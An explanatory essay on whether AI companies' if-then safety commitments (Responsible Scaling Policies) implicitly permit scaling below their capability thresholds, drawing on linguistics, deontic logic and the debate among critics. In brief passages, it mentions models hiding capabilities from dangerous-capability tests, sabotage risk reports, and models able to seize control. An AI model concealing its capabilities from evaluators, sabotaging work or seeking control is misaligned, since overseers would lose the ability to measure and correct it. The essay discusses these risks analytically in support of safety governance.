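# Do If-Then Commitments Implicitly Permit AI Scaling Below Their Thresholds?

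## If-then commitments and the burden of proof

In an if-then commitment, an artificial intelligence (AI) developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if one of its models has a specified dangerous capability, and to delay releasing or developing models if it needs time to get those safeguards ready. Since 2023, a dozen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published safety policies that consist largely of such promises. Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and people often use that name for all such policies. "Scaling" means building more capable models, whether through more computing power, more data or better methods. A commitment's threshold, or trigger, is the level of capability at which it calls for new safeguards or a halt.

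A developer that promises to act when a model reaches a threshold has said little about models below it, and people have long disagreed about what that implies. Critics hold that the promise makes everything below the threshold look acceptable and leaves others to prove danger. Defenders answer that a company can name some conditions for stopping without approving of everything else, and that a developer who has to test its models already bears a burden.

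### One commitment in four parts

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, worked through an example at length in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He invented the example because commercial and legal aims can make a company's own text less clear. The example has a threat, a capability threshold, a test and a required safeguard.

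The threat is that an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still would also want to. An expert might be able to coach a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video. If so, a model as good as the expert could coach anyone with access to it. Karnofsky treats this as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and in 2024 he thought even the best models probably lacked the ability.

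His threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the footnotes, he describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field. He adds that a "substantial chance" might be anything above 10 percent. Karnofsky leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, so even in an example built for clarity, two careful teams could put the threshold in different places.

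Testing is harder. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make and release a real weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that. Karnofsky goes through the substitutes, from the most faithful and expensive to the cheapest:

- Volunteers attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps of the real work, using a harmless stand-in for the dangerous material.
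- A human expert plays the part of a future model and advises novices over a chat program. This measures no actual model, but it shows researchers where novices need help, and the transcripts can supply questions for automatic tests.
- Testers put questions about chemistry and biology to the model itself, choosing tasks that are strictly easier than the real one. In 2024 this was the most common method.

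The cheap tests are informative mainly when a model fails them. If a model does badly on the easy task, its developer can argue that it would also fail at the hard one. Success shows little, since a model can answer textbook questions and still be a poor guide to months of laboratory work. Chris Painter, policy director of the nonprofit METR, calls the reasoning from failure an inability argument, because the model counts as safe on the grounds that it cannot do the harm, not that anyone has restrained it. His talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) describes the procedure. The developer sets harder and harder tasks until the model begins to fail some, and takes the failures as an upper bound on what the model can do.

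That bound is only as good as the testers' effort. A model that fails may succeed with a better prompt, further training or more tools. (A model may also pass because it has memorised similar tasks.) Developers try to allow for missed capabilities with a buffer, acting when tests suggest that a capability is near. In its first policy, Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources that go into training. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model that had just triggered the test would still fall short of the level that worried the company. A year later, Anthropic (2023) acknowledged on its policy's web page that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not yet give confident predictions of this sort.

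The required safeguard covers both release and storage. The developer may release a model with the tripwire capability only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both protections are needed because a thief who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot provide both should not deploy the model or even keep it. For Karnofsky, this probably means pausing further development once there are warning signs.

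He sees it as a merit that all this would reduce the risk "without affecting models lacking the tripwire capability." The critics base their complaint on this same feature.

### Who proposed the form and who adopted it

METR tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and in 2023 it still went by the name ARC Evals. It set out the general scheme in September of that year, crediting the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the design. As METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines it, an RSP specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on deploying or scaling until those measures improve. METR wanted each policy to cover five things:

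- limits, meaning the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe, or possibly unsafe;
- the protections a developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risks;
- procedures for catching early warning signs;
- a response, including readiness to pause if protections cannot catch up quickly;
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the developer keeps its word.

METR hoped to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. If the tests were accurate enough, development would halt where dangerous capabilities appeared and continue where they had not. Painter made the same case more bluntly in 2025, arguing that people who think the dangers remote or imaginary should have no objection, because if they are right the policy will never require anything. The pitch is effective because the policy requires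 almost nothing of sceptics until a test finds a dangerous capability. Whether that is reasonable depends on how far one trusts the tests.

METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and said that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It edited that passage in October 2023, after some readers worried that METR would seem to be offering conditional pauses as a good replacement for an immediate pause.

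Anthropic's policy came first, taking effect on September 19, 2023, a week before the date on METR's page. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework by mid-2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar frameworks, and four more joined later. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve published policies, including these three and nine from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* index listed six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had not published a framework.

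Not all of the twelve policies are complete if-then commitments. METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon and xAI, for instance, have thresholds and conditions for withholding a model from release, but METR does not list either among the companies with conditions for halting development. Such a policy does not require a company to stop developing its next model, even when a current one is above the threshold.

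The policies were still changing in late 2026. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause that February, in a rewrite led by Karnofsky, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In August, OpenAI said that it was rewriting its own framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks by July, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that these frameworks had "weak teeth", partly because some lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

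### Burden, standard and default

A burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal court the prosecution carries it, so if the evidence is thin the accused goes free, even when the jurors suspect guilt. The manufacturer of a new drug has to show the regulator that the drug is safe and effective, and if the trials are inconclusive it stays off the market, even though it may be good. The court and the regulator may be equally uncertain, but they differ in the default, which is what happens if nobody proves anything. Each default reflects a judgement about which mistake is worse. Courts would rather free a guilty person than jail an innocent one, and drug regulators would rather delay a good drug than approve a harmful one.

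By default, AI scaling either continues until someone shows that it is dangerous or waits until someone shows that it is safe. An affirmative safety rule sets the second default by requiring a developer to show that its risks are below an acceptable level before it proceeds.

The standard of proof, which is separate from the burden, is how strongly a side has to prove its case. Someone who sues a neighbour for damages carries the burden just as a prosecutor does, but usually only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

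Whether a developer may proceed can depend on both who bears the burden of proof and what standard they must meet. Suppose the available evidence puts the chance that a model has some dangerous capability at 30 percent. If those who want to stop must show danger to a standard of 95 percent, they fall short, and the developer continues. If the developer must instead show the absence of danger to the same standard, it reaches only 70 percent and has to stop. Lowering the standard can have the same effect as moving the burden. If those who want to stop bear the burden but have to meet a standard of only 5 percent, they meet it, and the developer again has to stop.

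A low enough standard of proof can have much of the effect of shifting the burden of proof. The buffers in company policies are a step in that direction, since they bring in safeguards before anyone has shown that a model has the capability. (The 10 percent in Karnofsky's tripwire is the novice's chance of success, which is part of the definition of the capability. The standard of proof is how sure anyone must be that a model has that capability.) A low standard does not help when nobody has run a test or the tests were for the wrong danger, because then there is no evidence to weigh and the side with the burden loses.

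Carrying the burden of proof is also different from doing the testing. A developer can design, run and pay for every test and still be allowed to proceed whenever the results are unclear, if the rule is that it stops only on a positive finding. Another developer might run the same tests under a rule that it proceeds only on a negative finding. The two would look the same to outsiders until a test gave an ambiguous result.

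Whether if-then commitments implicitly permit scaling below their thresholds involves three questions, which may have different answers. The first is whether a policy's wording allows a developer to proceed with any model that has not reached the trigger, or leaves that undecided.

A document that grants no permission to scale may still function as permission in practice if developers treat a finding that a model is below the threshold as sufficient reason to proceed, and nobody is in a position to ask them for further justification.

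Williams and Freund write that the company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Lawmakers who adopted the if-then form may also have adopted its default, which requires the state to show danger before it can restrain a developer. Or the form may have given them a base for stricter duties than any company had accepted for itself.

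## What a conditional promise says about models below its threshold

A developer that promises to stop when a model reaches a threshold has not promised either to stop or to continue below it, so it could halt every model at half that level without breaking the promise. "If it rains, the match is off" has the same form. On a dry day the match may go ahead, or a frozen pitch may prevent it. Someone who concludes from dry weather that the match must be on is denying the antecedent, the fallacy of inferring "if not A, then not B" from "if A, then B".

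Karnofsky pointed out in 2023 that people who accept some grounds for pausing have not thereby ruled out others. If the choice had been his, he would have had the whole world pause immediately, because he found it hard to rule out that a modest scale-up from the best existing models would bring catastrophic risk. He also supported RSPs, although Anthropic had just published one that placed those same models below its threshold. Either position may be wrong, but the two are consistent, and they would not be if a promise to stop at a threshold literally contained permission to continue below it.

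The critics' claim therefore depends on the word "implicitly". This is a reasonable basis for it, since people regularly convey more than their sentences literally mean.

### Why people hear "only if"

*On Invited Inferences* (1971), by the linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky, discusses the sentence "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." A child who hears it will assume that there is no money without mowing, though the speaker has not said so. Linguists call this conditional perfection, because the hearer turns an "if" into an "if and only if". The assumption is sensible, since a speaker who meant to hand over five dollars regardless would have had no reason to mention the lawn. But the speaker can cancel the suggestion without contradiction by adding that there may be five dollars anyway because it is the child's birthday. Linguists use this kind of cancelling to test whether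 a sentence means something or only suggests it.

In *Suppressing Valid Inferences with Conditionals* (1989), the psychologist Ruth Byrne measured how often people make this inference. Her participants read that if a woman has an essay to write, she will study late in the library. They then learned that she had no essay to write, and chose between three conclusions: she will study late, she will not, or she may or may not. Only the last is justified, but participants concluded 46 percent of the time that she would not study late. Another group, which also read that she would study late if she had textbooks to read, drew that conclusion only 4 percent of the time.

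Byrne's sentence describes a student's habits, while a developer is making a promise about its own conduct and is widely known to have commercial reasons to keep scaling. Readers are therefore probably more tempted to draw the inference from an AI company's policy than from Byrne's sentence about the library.

How hearers interpret a conditional also depends on the question the speaker seems to be answering. Kai von Fintel argued in *Conditional Strengthening* (2001) that hearers take "if" to mean "if and only if" when they treat the conditional as a complete answer to a question about the outcome, such as "When will you give me five dollars?" If a child instead asks "What happens if I mow the lawn?", the reply "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" describes one case and leaves the others open.

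Company policies look like answers to "When will you stop?" In the "limits" part of its template, METR asks "which specific observations about dangerous capabilities would indicate" that further scaling is unsafe or strongly might be. A developer that answers with a list invites readers to assume the list is complete.

Readers who remember that METR hoped to win over both supporters and opponents of a moratorium have less reason to interpret if-then commitments as permission to scale below their thresholds. Commitments chosen for that purpose reflect what the parties can agree on, and each party may privately believe that much more is needed. Karnofsky saw a risk that people would treat RSPs as sufficient on their own, and thought that supporters should be open about their wider views. Such openness can correct the impression, but only for people who read the supporter's essay as well as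 the company's policy.

Readers who draw the inference may believe different things as a result. Perfecting "if a model reaches the threshold, we will stop" gives "if it does not, we will not stop", which is a forecast of the company's behaviour. Getting from there to "we may go on" takes a further step, and getting to "the model is safe" takes another. A company might keep scaling for fear of its competitors while believing the risk too high. Anyone who had taken the forecast as an assurance of safety would then be wrong, even though the forecast itself was right.

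### Weak and strong permission

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, distinguishes weak from strong permission. In *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called an act weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if the rule-maker has also considered the act and decided to allow it. Flying a kite is only weakly permitted in a park that has no rule about kites, but it is strongly permitted if a sign there welcomes them.

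An if-then commitment leaves a developer with weak permission to scale below the threshold, because nothing in the commitment forbids it. But the developer already had that permission before it wrote the policy, when it could train anything the law allowed. The policy removed part of that freedom, so it would be odd to say that it granted the rest. Critics who want to find a permission in the document itself need to show strong permission, which they can do only by reading the particular text.

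It matters whether a policy explicitly permits release, which is called strong permission, or just doesn't prohibit it. Suppose an employee believes that a model is too dangerous to release even though it is below every threshold. Managers can point to a clause allowing release if the policy has one, but otherwise they have to answer the objection on its merits. Strong permission can also override a broader ban. If a park bans vehicles, for example, ambulances are banned too unless the rules explicitly allow them.

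### Texts that leave the question open

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, says almost nothing about models below its thresholds. The company defined "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations, and planned how it would respond when models approach or reach them. For other models, it aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The framework therefore weakly permits scaling and sets a schedule for checking whether that permission still holds.

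The commitments companies made in Seoul that same month are harder to classify because their thresholds are for risk rather than capability. Signatories agreed to identify the point at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to assess whether a model had passed it, and to monitor how close other models were. If a model met the threshold, they would continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds".

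"Only if" rules out going on without the assessment, but does not imply that a favourable assessment is enough. The word "intolerable" suggests permission more strongly than the logic of the sentence does, because a reader who learns where risk becomes intolerable will naturally suppose that any lower risk is tolerable.

### Texts that allow scaling to continue

OpenAI came closer to express permission in the trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework graded models from low to critical. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Strictly, these are again necessary conditions, and meeting them does not guarantee that a model may proceed. But people do read such conditions as saying what is allowed, and OpenAI had at least considered the lower grades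 and named them. In April 2025 it dropped the low and medium grades and kept only High and Critical, leaving no grade for models below High.

METR's definition of an RSP requires more than a conditional promise. The developer must also name a level of capability that it is "prepared to handle safely", which is an explicit claim about models below that level.

METR was less consistent about what justifies continuing. In its summary it expected development to continue "in cases where worries about dangerous capabilities have not yet emerged". Further down the page, in a nearly identical sentence, it expected development to continue where those worries "were overblown". Worries that have not yet emerged may still turn out to be correct, whereas calling them overblown implies that somebody has looked and found little. The two wordings would be equivalent if tests were perfect. When tests are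 imperfect, the first wording allows scaling if no danger has been found, while the second requires evidence that the danger is absent.

Anthropic went furthest in its first policy, in September 2023. It defined ASL-2 models, the category just below its threshold, as those that "do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe" but show early signs of the necessary capabilities. This definition states outright that models below the threshold are free of catastrophic risk, so readers don't need conditional perfection to infer it.

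Anthropic tested models for warning signs of the next level, ASL-3, and a model that showed none stayed at ASL-2. By definition, an ASL-2 model posed no risk of catastrophe, even though Anthropic conceded in the same document that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models". The company was more careful when it discussed an actual model, Claude 2. It estimated that Claude 2 and its rivals did not yet appear to present significant risks of catastrophe, and warned of a real risk that the next generation would qualify for ASL-3.

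Nor did the 2023 policy leave models below the threshold without duties. At ASL-2 the company promised to:

- publish a model card for each significant new model, describing its capabilities and limits;
- enforce a policy on acceptable use and train its models to refuse harmful requests;
- protect the weights against opportunistic thieves;
- keep testing for signs of ASL-3.

Anthropic already did most of these things or had promised the White House that July that it would, so they probably slowed it very little. But they do show that models below the threshold were still subject to rules, though lighter ones.

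The same policy also allowed Anthropic to resume scaling after a model had triggered a test. If the company lacked the safeguards for the next level, it would pause training and study the model. If it then decided that the test had been too conservative and that the model was not close to the dangerous level, it would write new tests, update the policy and resume. This provision is reasonable, given that the tests were meant to trigger early. It also meant that triggering a test did not establish whether a model had crossed the real threshold, and that Anthropic would decide whether it had.

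Some supporters read responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as prohibiting further scaling until an evaluation permits it. *RSPs are pauses done right* describes the central idea as laboratories scaling only when evaluations determine that more scaling is appropriate. Critics think the name alone suggests the opposite, and one quoted in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* objected that "responsible scaling" makes continuing to scale the default. A policy that says only "if X, then stop" does not settle which reading is right. To prohibit scaling by default, a company has to write down the conditions that would permit it.

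### Permission in return for an argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) no longer allowed the company to treat a model as below the threshold merely because no test had shown otherwise. The company had to compile a Capability Report making "an affirmative case for why the Capability Threshold is sufficiently far away". If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, upgrade its safeguards to ASL-3 and check whether the model needed stronger ones.

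The case had four parts. The company had to show that it had mapped the most likely and consequential ways the capability could lead to harm and was not overlooking another route with substantial risk. Its tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful results from a version of the model that had no safety training to hide what it could do. Finally, it had to forecast informally whether further training and better techniques would change the results before the next full round of tests.

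The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decided whether the case was good enough. If they decided to deploy, they would first share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a possible "substantial period" in which this rule would lead it to apply the stronger safeguards because it could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction, even though its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

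Once the company has made its case, this version of the policy expressly permits scaling. The company "may deploy or store" a model that is far enough from the existing thresholds, and "may also continue to train more capable models", with assessments as before. In von Wright's terms, this is strong permission. The policy therefore permits scaling more plainly than a bare if-then promise would, but sets a stricter condition for it. Critics are right that this version allows scaling below its threshold, but they cannot fairly say that it does so by default.

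The affirmative case concerns only how far a model is from a particular capability, and a model that lacks one harmful capability may have another. The 2024 policy had thresholds in two areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the automation of AI research. It listed cyber operations separately, as a capability that could pose serious risks and might need stronger safeguards, but set no threshold for it. A model could therefore be far from both thresholds, and qualify for deployment under the clause, while being able to carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

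The company might have replied that its case must also rule out overlooked threats. But that requirement appears within the analysis of each capability threshold, so it is unclear whether it covers a danger that has no threshold.

Anthropic's policy opened with a broader commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks at acceptable levels. Read literally, that commitment forbids releasing the model that is dangerous at hacking, while the specific clause allows it. By the usual way of reading rules, the specific permission would take precedence, just as a park's rule admitting ambulances overrides its general ban on vehicles. A footnote in the policy leaves unintended ambiguities to the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive.

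Anthropic also did not require a new argument for every model. It would first check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through the full assessment, meaning a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques. If the model was not, "no further testing is necessary" unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it, and the new model relied on the argument for its predecessor. Anthropic did not treat all models below a threshold as equally safe, though. If a model was only just below one, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step until the ASL-3 measures were ready.

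Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May, still required the company to argue that a model was below its thresholds. By then Anthropic had split those thresholds into two levels for weapons and two for AI research, but it still counted a model as over a threshold unless it could show otherwise.

### Silence again, and a correction

As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic removed its general promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Its remaining promises to delay depended on competitors. In an appendix, Anthropic promised to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, and it lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is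 contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic has yet to match their safety measures. "Highly capable" models are those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

A reader of that list could easily conclude that Anthropic would not pause in any other situation. Five weeks later, the company added a sentence saying that the commitments "do not preclude us from taking cautionary action", including holding back from training or deploying models in other circumstances. Anthropic explained that readers had noted places where its language could be clearer, and that it had been just as free to pause under the February text. The company was cancelling an invited inference, and its explanation closely follows Karnofsky's 2023 point, in that the list had never been presented as complete.

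It is hard to say how much the new sentence will help. Byrne's participants stopped making the mistake when they read of a specific second reason for staying late. Anthropic named no second condition for pausing and said only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases that the list does not cover. The sentence corrects the forecast that Anthropic will always continue below its triggers, but continuing is as permissible as before because the company is still free not to pause.

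The company had used this kind of freedom shortly before the rewrite. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, because it was becoming harder to be confident that a model had not crossed the threshold.

Readers had earlier made the opposite mistake. Williams and Freund note that many people took the old promise to pause as binding, although a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In Byrne's experiment, participants who were told that the woman had an essay to write concluded 96 percent of the time that she would study late. The figure dropped to 38 percent among those who had also read that she would study late if the library stayed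 open, since the library might be shut. An escape clause in the main text of the policy might have made its readers similarly cautious. Few seem to have taken much notice of the footnote, and according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic did not correct the impression that the promise was binding.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires the company to give reasons even for models below its thresholds. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models, whatever their capabilities, and explain "whether, and if so why" it believes that their benefits justify their risks. The 2024 policy required a narrower argument, that particular capabilities were far away, but that argument had to succeed before the company could treat a model as below the threshold. A Risk Report may appear months after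 a release. A significantly more capable model requires a separate published analysis when it goes public, but the reporting rules do not require the company to show that the benefits outweigh the risks before releasing it.

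## The critics' case that scaling becomes the default

Critics objected to this way of governing AI before any company had published a policy. They worried about what people do when a test finds nothing, so their objection can apply even where no clause expressly permits scaling. The objection combines several arguments, and a reader can accept some of them without accepting the others.

### Auditors who have to prove danger

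In April 2023, five months before Anthropic's first policy, Akash Wasil wrote *Shifting the burden of proof* about testing language models for dangerous abilities. He noticed that some people in the field expected testers to find evidence of danger, and assumed a model was safe if they found none. He had heard people say that companies should be free to deploy a model as long as ARC Evals (now METR) could not find anything wrong with it. Wasil thought developers should have to provide evidence of safety, and that a government or government-approved body should review it.

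One practical reason he gave was that independent auditors will usually have less money and expertise than the developer, and less access to its newest models. If the auditors carry the burden of proof, these handicaps help the developer, because a poorly equipped auditor finds less, but if the developer carries it, weak testing counts against the developer. This argument doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, so someone who thinks today's models are harmless can still agree that whoever holds the evidence should have to produce it.

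After Anthropic and METR set out their schemes that September, critics raised the same objection against them. One, quoted in *Why do you think RSPs don’t put the burden of proof*, described the approach as a regime of "just keep going until we can prove" danger, and thought governments might be willing to start with something stricter. Another comment objected that the framework presumes companies may keep scaling until danger is clear and imminent, and predicted that regulators would entrench that presumption. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* read METR's template to mean that developers would continue "if and only if" their own testers failed to elicit a dangerous capability.

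METR had not written "if and only if", so a defender could attribute the critics' reading to conditional perfection, the tendency to hear "if" as "if and only if". But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described his company's policy in much the same way, telling a podcast in October 2023 that it "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Adam Scholl brought up the remark in the discussion of *RSPs are pauses done right*. Critics who saw permission to scale below the threshold were at least describing what Amodei expected to happen.

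In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Nate Soares wanted AI developers to make not scaling their default. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about smarter-than-human AI, published the piece just before Britain's summit in November 2023. Soares would have been less alarmed if developers had promised not to scale "unless we really need to" and listed the signs that would show they needed to. Instead, he wrote, they scaled by default, and only the most conscientious gave conditions for stopping, which he found vague. He still thought it was good for companies to start naming such conditions, and he ranked Anthropic's policy the best of the six he reviewed, though he gave all six companies an F.

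Wasil would let a company proceed once it had shown that its model was safe. Soares's rule would make even that company wait until there was some need for a stronger model. Soares left the list of needs blank but probably expected it to be short, since he argued elsewhere in the essay for an indefinite halt.

Anthropic's 2024 policy partly addressed Wasil's concern, because the company had to argue that a model was far from its thresholds before treating it as below them. However, Anthropic's own executives judged the argument, whereas Wasil had wanted a government to do so. Zvi Mowshowitz made a new version of the complaint after the 2026 rewrite. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he considered the main change to be that Anthropic no longer promised to withhold a potentially unsafe model if another company had released one first. He asked why anyone else should make the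 commitment if Anthropic could not. If he is right, Anthropic may not stop even when it has good evidence of danger, because its decision also depends on what its competitors do.

### A mistake that cannot be undone

Wasil also argued that developers can correct the mistake of delaying a safe model, but not the mistake of going ahead with a catastrophic one. Going ahead could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, while waiting would delay the model's benefits by a few years or decades.

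Let *p* be the chance that the next step in scaling is catastrophic, *L* the loss if it is, and *B* the benefit of going ahead now instead of later if it is not. Going ahead has a positive expected value only if (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, so *p* must be below *B* / (*B* + *L*). If the catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the delay, *p* must be below about 0.1 percent.

This argument supports a low standard of proof but leaves open who should bear the burden. In practice, though, the outcome would often depend on who bears it, because no existing test can distinguish a 0.1 percent risk from a 1 percent risk.

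People who roughly agree about the size of the risk can therefore disagree about whether to proceed. A defender of RSPs, replying to the critic in *Why do you think RSPs don't put the burden of proof*, put the overall risk at less than 1 percent as long as Anthropic could truthfully say that its tests placed a model below ASL-3, and considered that fairly safe. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* also thought that the current and next generations of models were unlikely to threaten human existence, but did not trust anyone's intuition enough to say that the risk was below 1 percent for each tenfold increase in computing power. One percent of the world's population is about 80 million people, none of whom had agreed to take that risk. The commenter worried that RSPs "bake in (and legitimise)" the assumption that scaling in the near term carries only a trivial risk.

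Wasil made the comparison of mistakes look more lopsided than it is. A reader of his post pointed out that a company that waits while its rivals do not may lose its lead to a less careful developer, in which case waiting would do more harm than the delay alone. The argument therefore works better for a rule that binds every developer, which is what Wasil proposed, than for a promise by one of them. Another reader complained that the US drug regulator had kept safe and effective medicines from patients. Such delays lead to deaths, though even a very large number of deaths would be far less bad than extinction.

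The argument from the stakes also risks forbidding many activities that nobody wants to stop, because almost any probability is too high if the loss is large enough. Critics who rely on this argument need some reason to believe that the probability is more than negligible, even if it need not be large.

### Dangers nobody thought to test for

Wasil's remaining reason was that tests may miss the danger, because a model might have an incentive to hide what it can do or might acquire a dangerous ability suddenly. He accepted that progress might be gradual and failures easy to notice, but did not want to rely on that.

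Joe Collman developed this point in October 2023 in a comment on *RSPs are pauses done right*. He wrote that "blank map is not blank territory" and argued that a developer needs strong evidence that there are no catastrophic problems nobody has thought of, even if it has tests for every problem anyone has thought of and good reasons to expect those tests to work. If the developer cannot estimate the chance of such unforeseen problems, Collman argued, it should pause until it can.

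Better testing for known dangers does not answer this objection, because even perfect tests for ten dangerous capabilities cannot show whether there is an eleventh. Collman compared designing safety measures around known problems to training a model on its own exam questions. He wondered whether keeping some known problems secret might help researchers see if safety measures also dealt with problems their designers had not heard of. Paul Christiano replied that nobody can move the burden of proof by fiat, and that governments would need more than the possibility of unknown dangers before they acted.

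Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who wrote *RSPs are pauses done right*, had two answers. One was that dangerous capabilities tend to rise together, so a test for any of them gives some warning of the rest. That would include the eleventh capability as long as it improved along with the other ten. A commenter doubted that the correlation would last, because a company that wants to pass a test will work to suppress the ability being tested and may leave the untested ones unchanged.

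Hubinger's other answer was to require a different kind of test for models that might be able to seize control. Developers would have to prove that they understood such a model well enough to detect any problems their other tests had missed. He acknowledged that nobody could do this in 2023, and he wanted policies to leave an explicit gap for the test. Developers that reached such models without filling the gap would have to stop scaling. This meets Collman's objection for the most powerful models, but developers would still rely on tests for known capabilities for models judged too weak to take over.

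Even those tests are less reliable than they look, according to the AI researcher David Krueger. In a comment on *RSPs are pauses done right*, he disputed Hubinger's claim that developers could measure capabilities reliably with enough careful work. Better prompts and tools can bring out abilities that a test missed, and any future user might find them. Krueger pointed out that new techniques arrive unpredictably. One example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem step by step. Hubinger conceded that he had probably put the claim too strongly, but thought the problem manageable because such techniques had so far added little. Chain of thought, he said, was "just not that helpful on most tasks". Less than a year later, however, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason in this way at length, which did far better than its predecessor at mathematics and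 programming.

The commenter aysja, also writing under *RSPs are pauses done right*, was more concerned with how testing affects the people who do it. Under pressure to produce something measurable, they may look "under the streetlight", using the measurements they already have in place of the ones they need. aysja had seen this in neuroscience. Reaction times and the brain's electrical activity are easy to record, so researchers record both while changing the number of green blocks on a screen, and call the relationship a kind of attention. Many of them admit privately that they have no idea what attention is, but the experiments continue and give everyone the impression of progress.

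aysja feared that AI testing would go the same way. As results and conferences accumulated, the public and the researchers themselves would come to believe that they understood AI systems better than they did. If so, a new test could do harm even if it worked as designed, by making people more confident than the result justified. Hubinger protested that he had been explicit about which tests worked and which did not yet exist. He had, but aysja was worried about what people would take away from the whole enterprise, and one author's caveats may not do much about that.

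The argument from unknown dangers depends more on ignorance of the risk than on a high estimate of it. Under Collman's rule, a developer that could not work out the risk would have to pause, however high or low the risk actually was. A developer cannot list problems that nobody has thought of, so it could meet Collman's demand only by understanding its models far better than anyone did in 2023.

### "Responsible", "scaling" and "until"

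Some critics objected to the name itself. Collman accepted "responsible" but wanted "scaling" removed. A "responsible fishing policy" implies that fishing can be done responsibly and will continue within limits. In his view, a company that wants people to believe it might stop scaling should not name its policy after scaling. He suggested "responsible training and deployment policy" instead. A participant in the dialogue *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* was also wary, because they had seen people redefine "AI alignment" and suspected that this happens whenever someone tries to influence large institutions.

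The complaint about the name applies mainly to Anthropic. OpenAI told the British government in 2023 that it preferred "Risk-Informed Development Policy", because better algorithms can sharply increase capabilities without any increase in scale, and it later chose the name "Preparedness Framework". The title of Google DeepMind's framework doesn't mention scaling either. If the presumption that scaling will continue came only from the name, it would be absent from most of the industry's policies.

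Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, found the same presumption in how people talked about pausing. In March 2023 his institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should press companies to write that condition into their RSPs. Aguirre replied in the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right* that nobody should presume the pause will be temporary, because developers may reach a point where they do not know how to make the next generation safe, and making it safe may not even be possible.

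Aguirre also doubted that a company could be trusted to decide when its own pause should end. If a company has promised to pause "until" it believes things are safe, the competitive pressure that drives scaling also discourages it from pausing and, once it has paused, encourages it to find the safeguards adequate. He wanted developers to show outside organisations that scaling was safe before they resumed.

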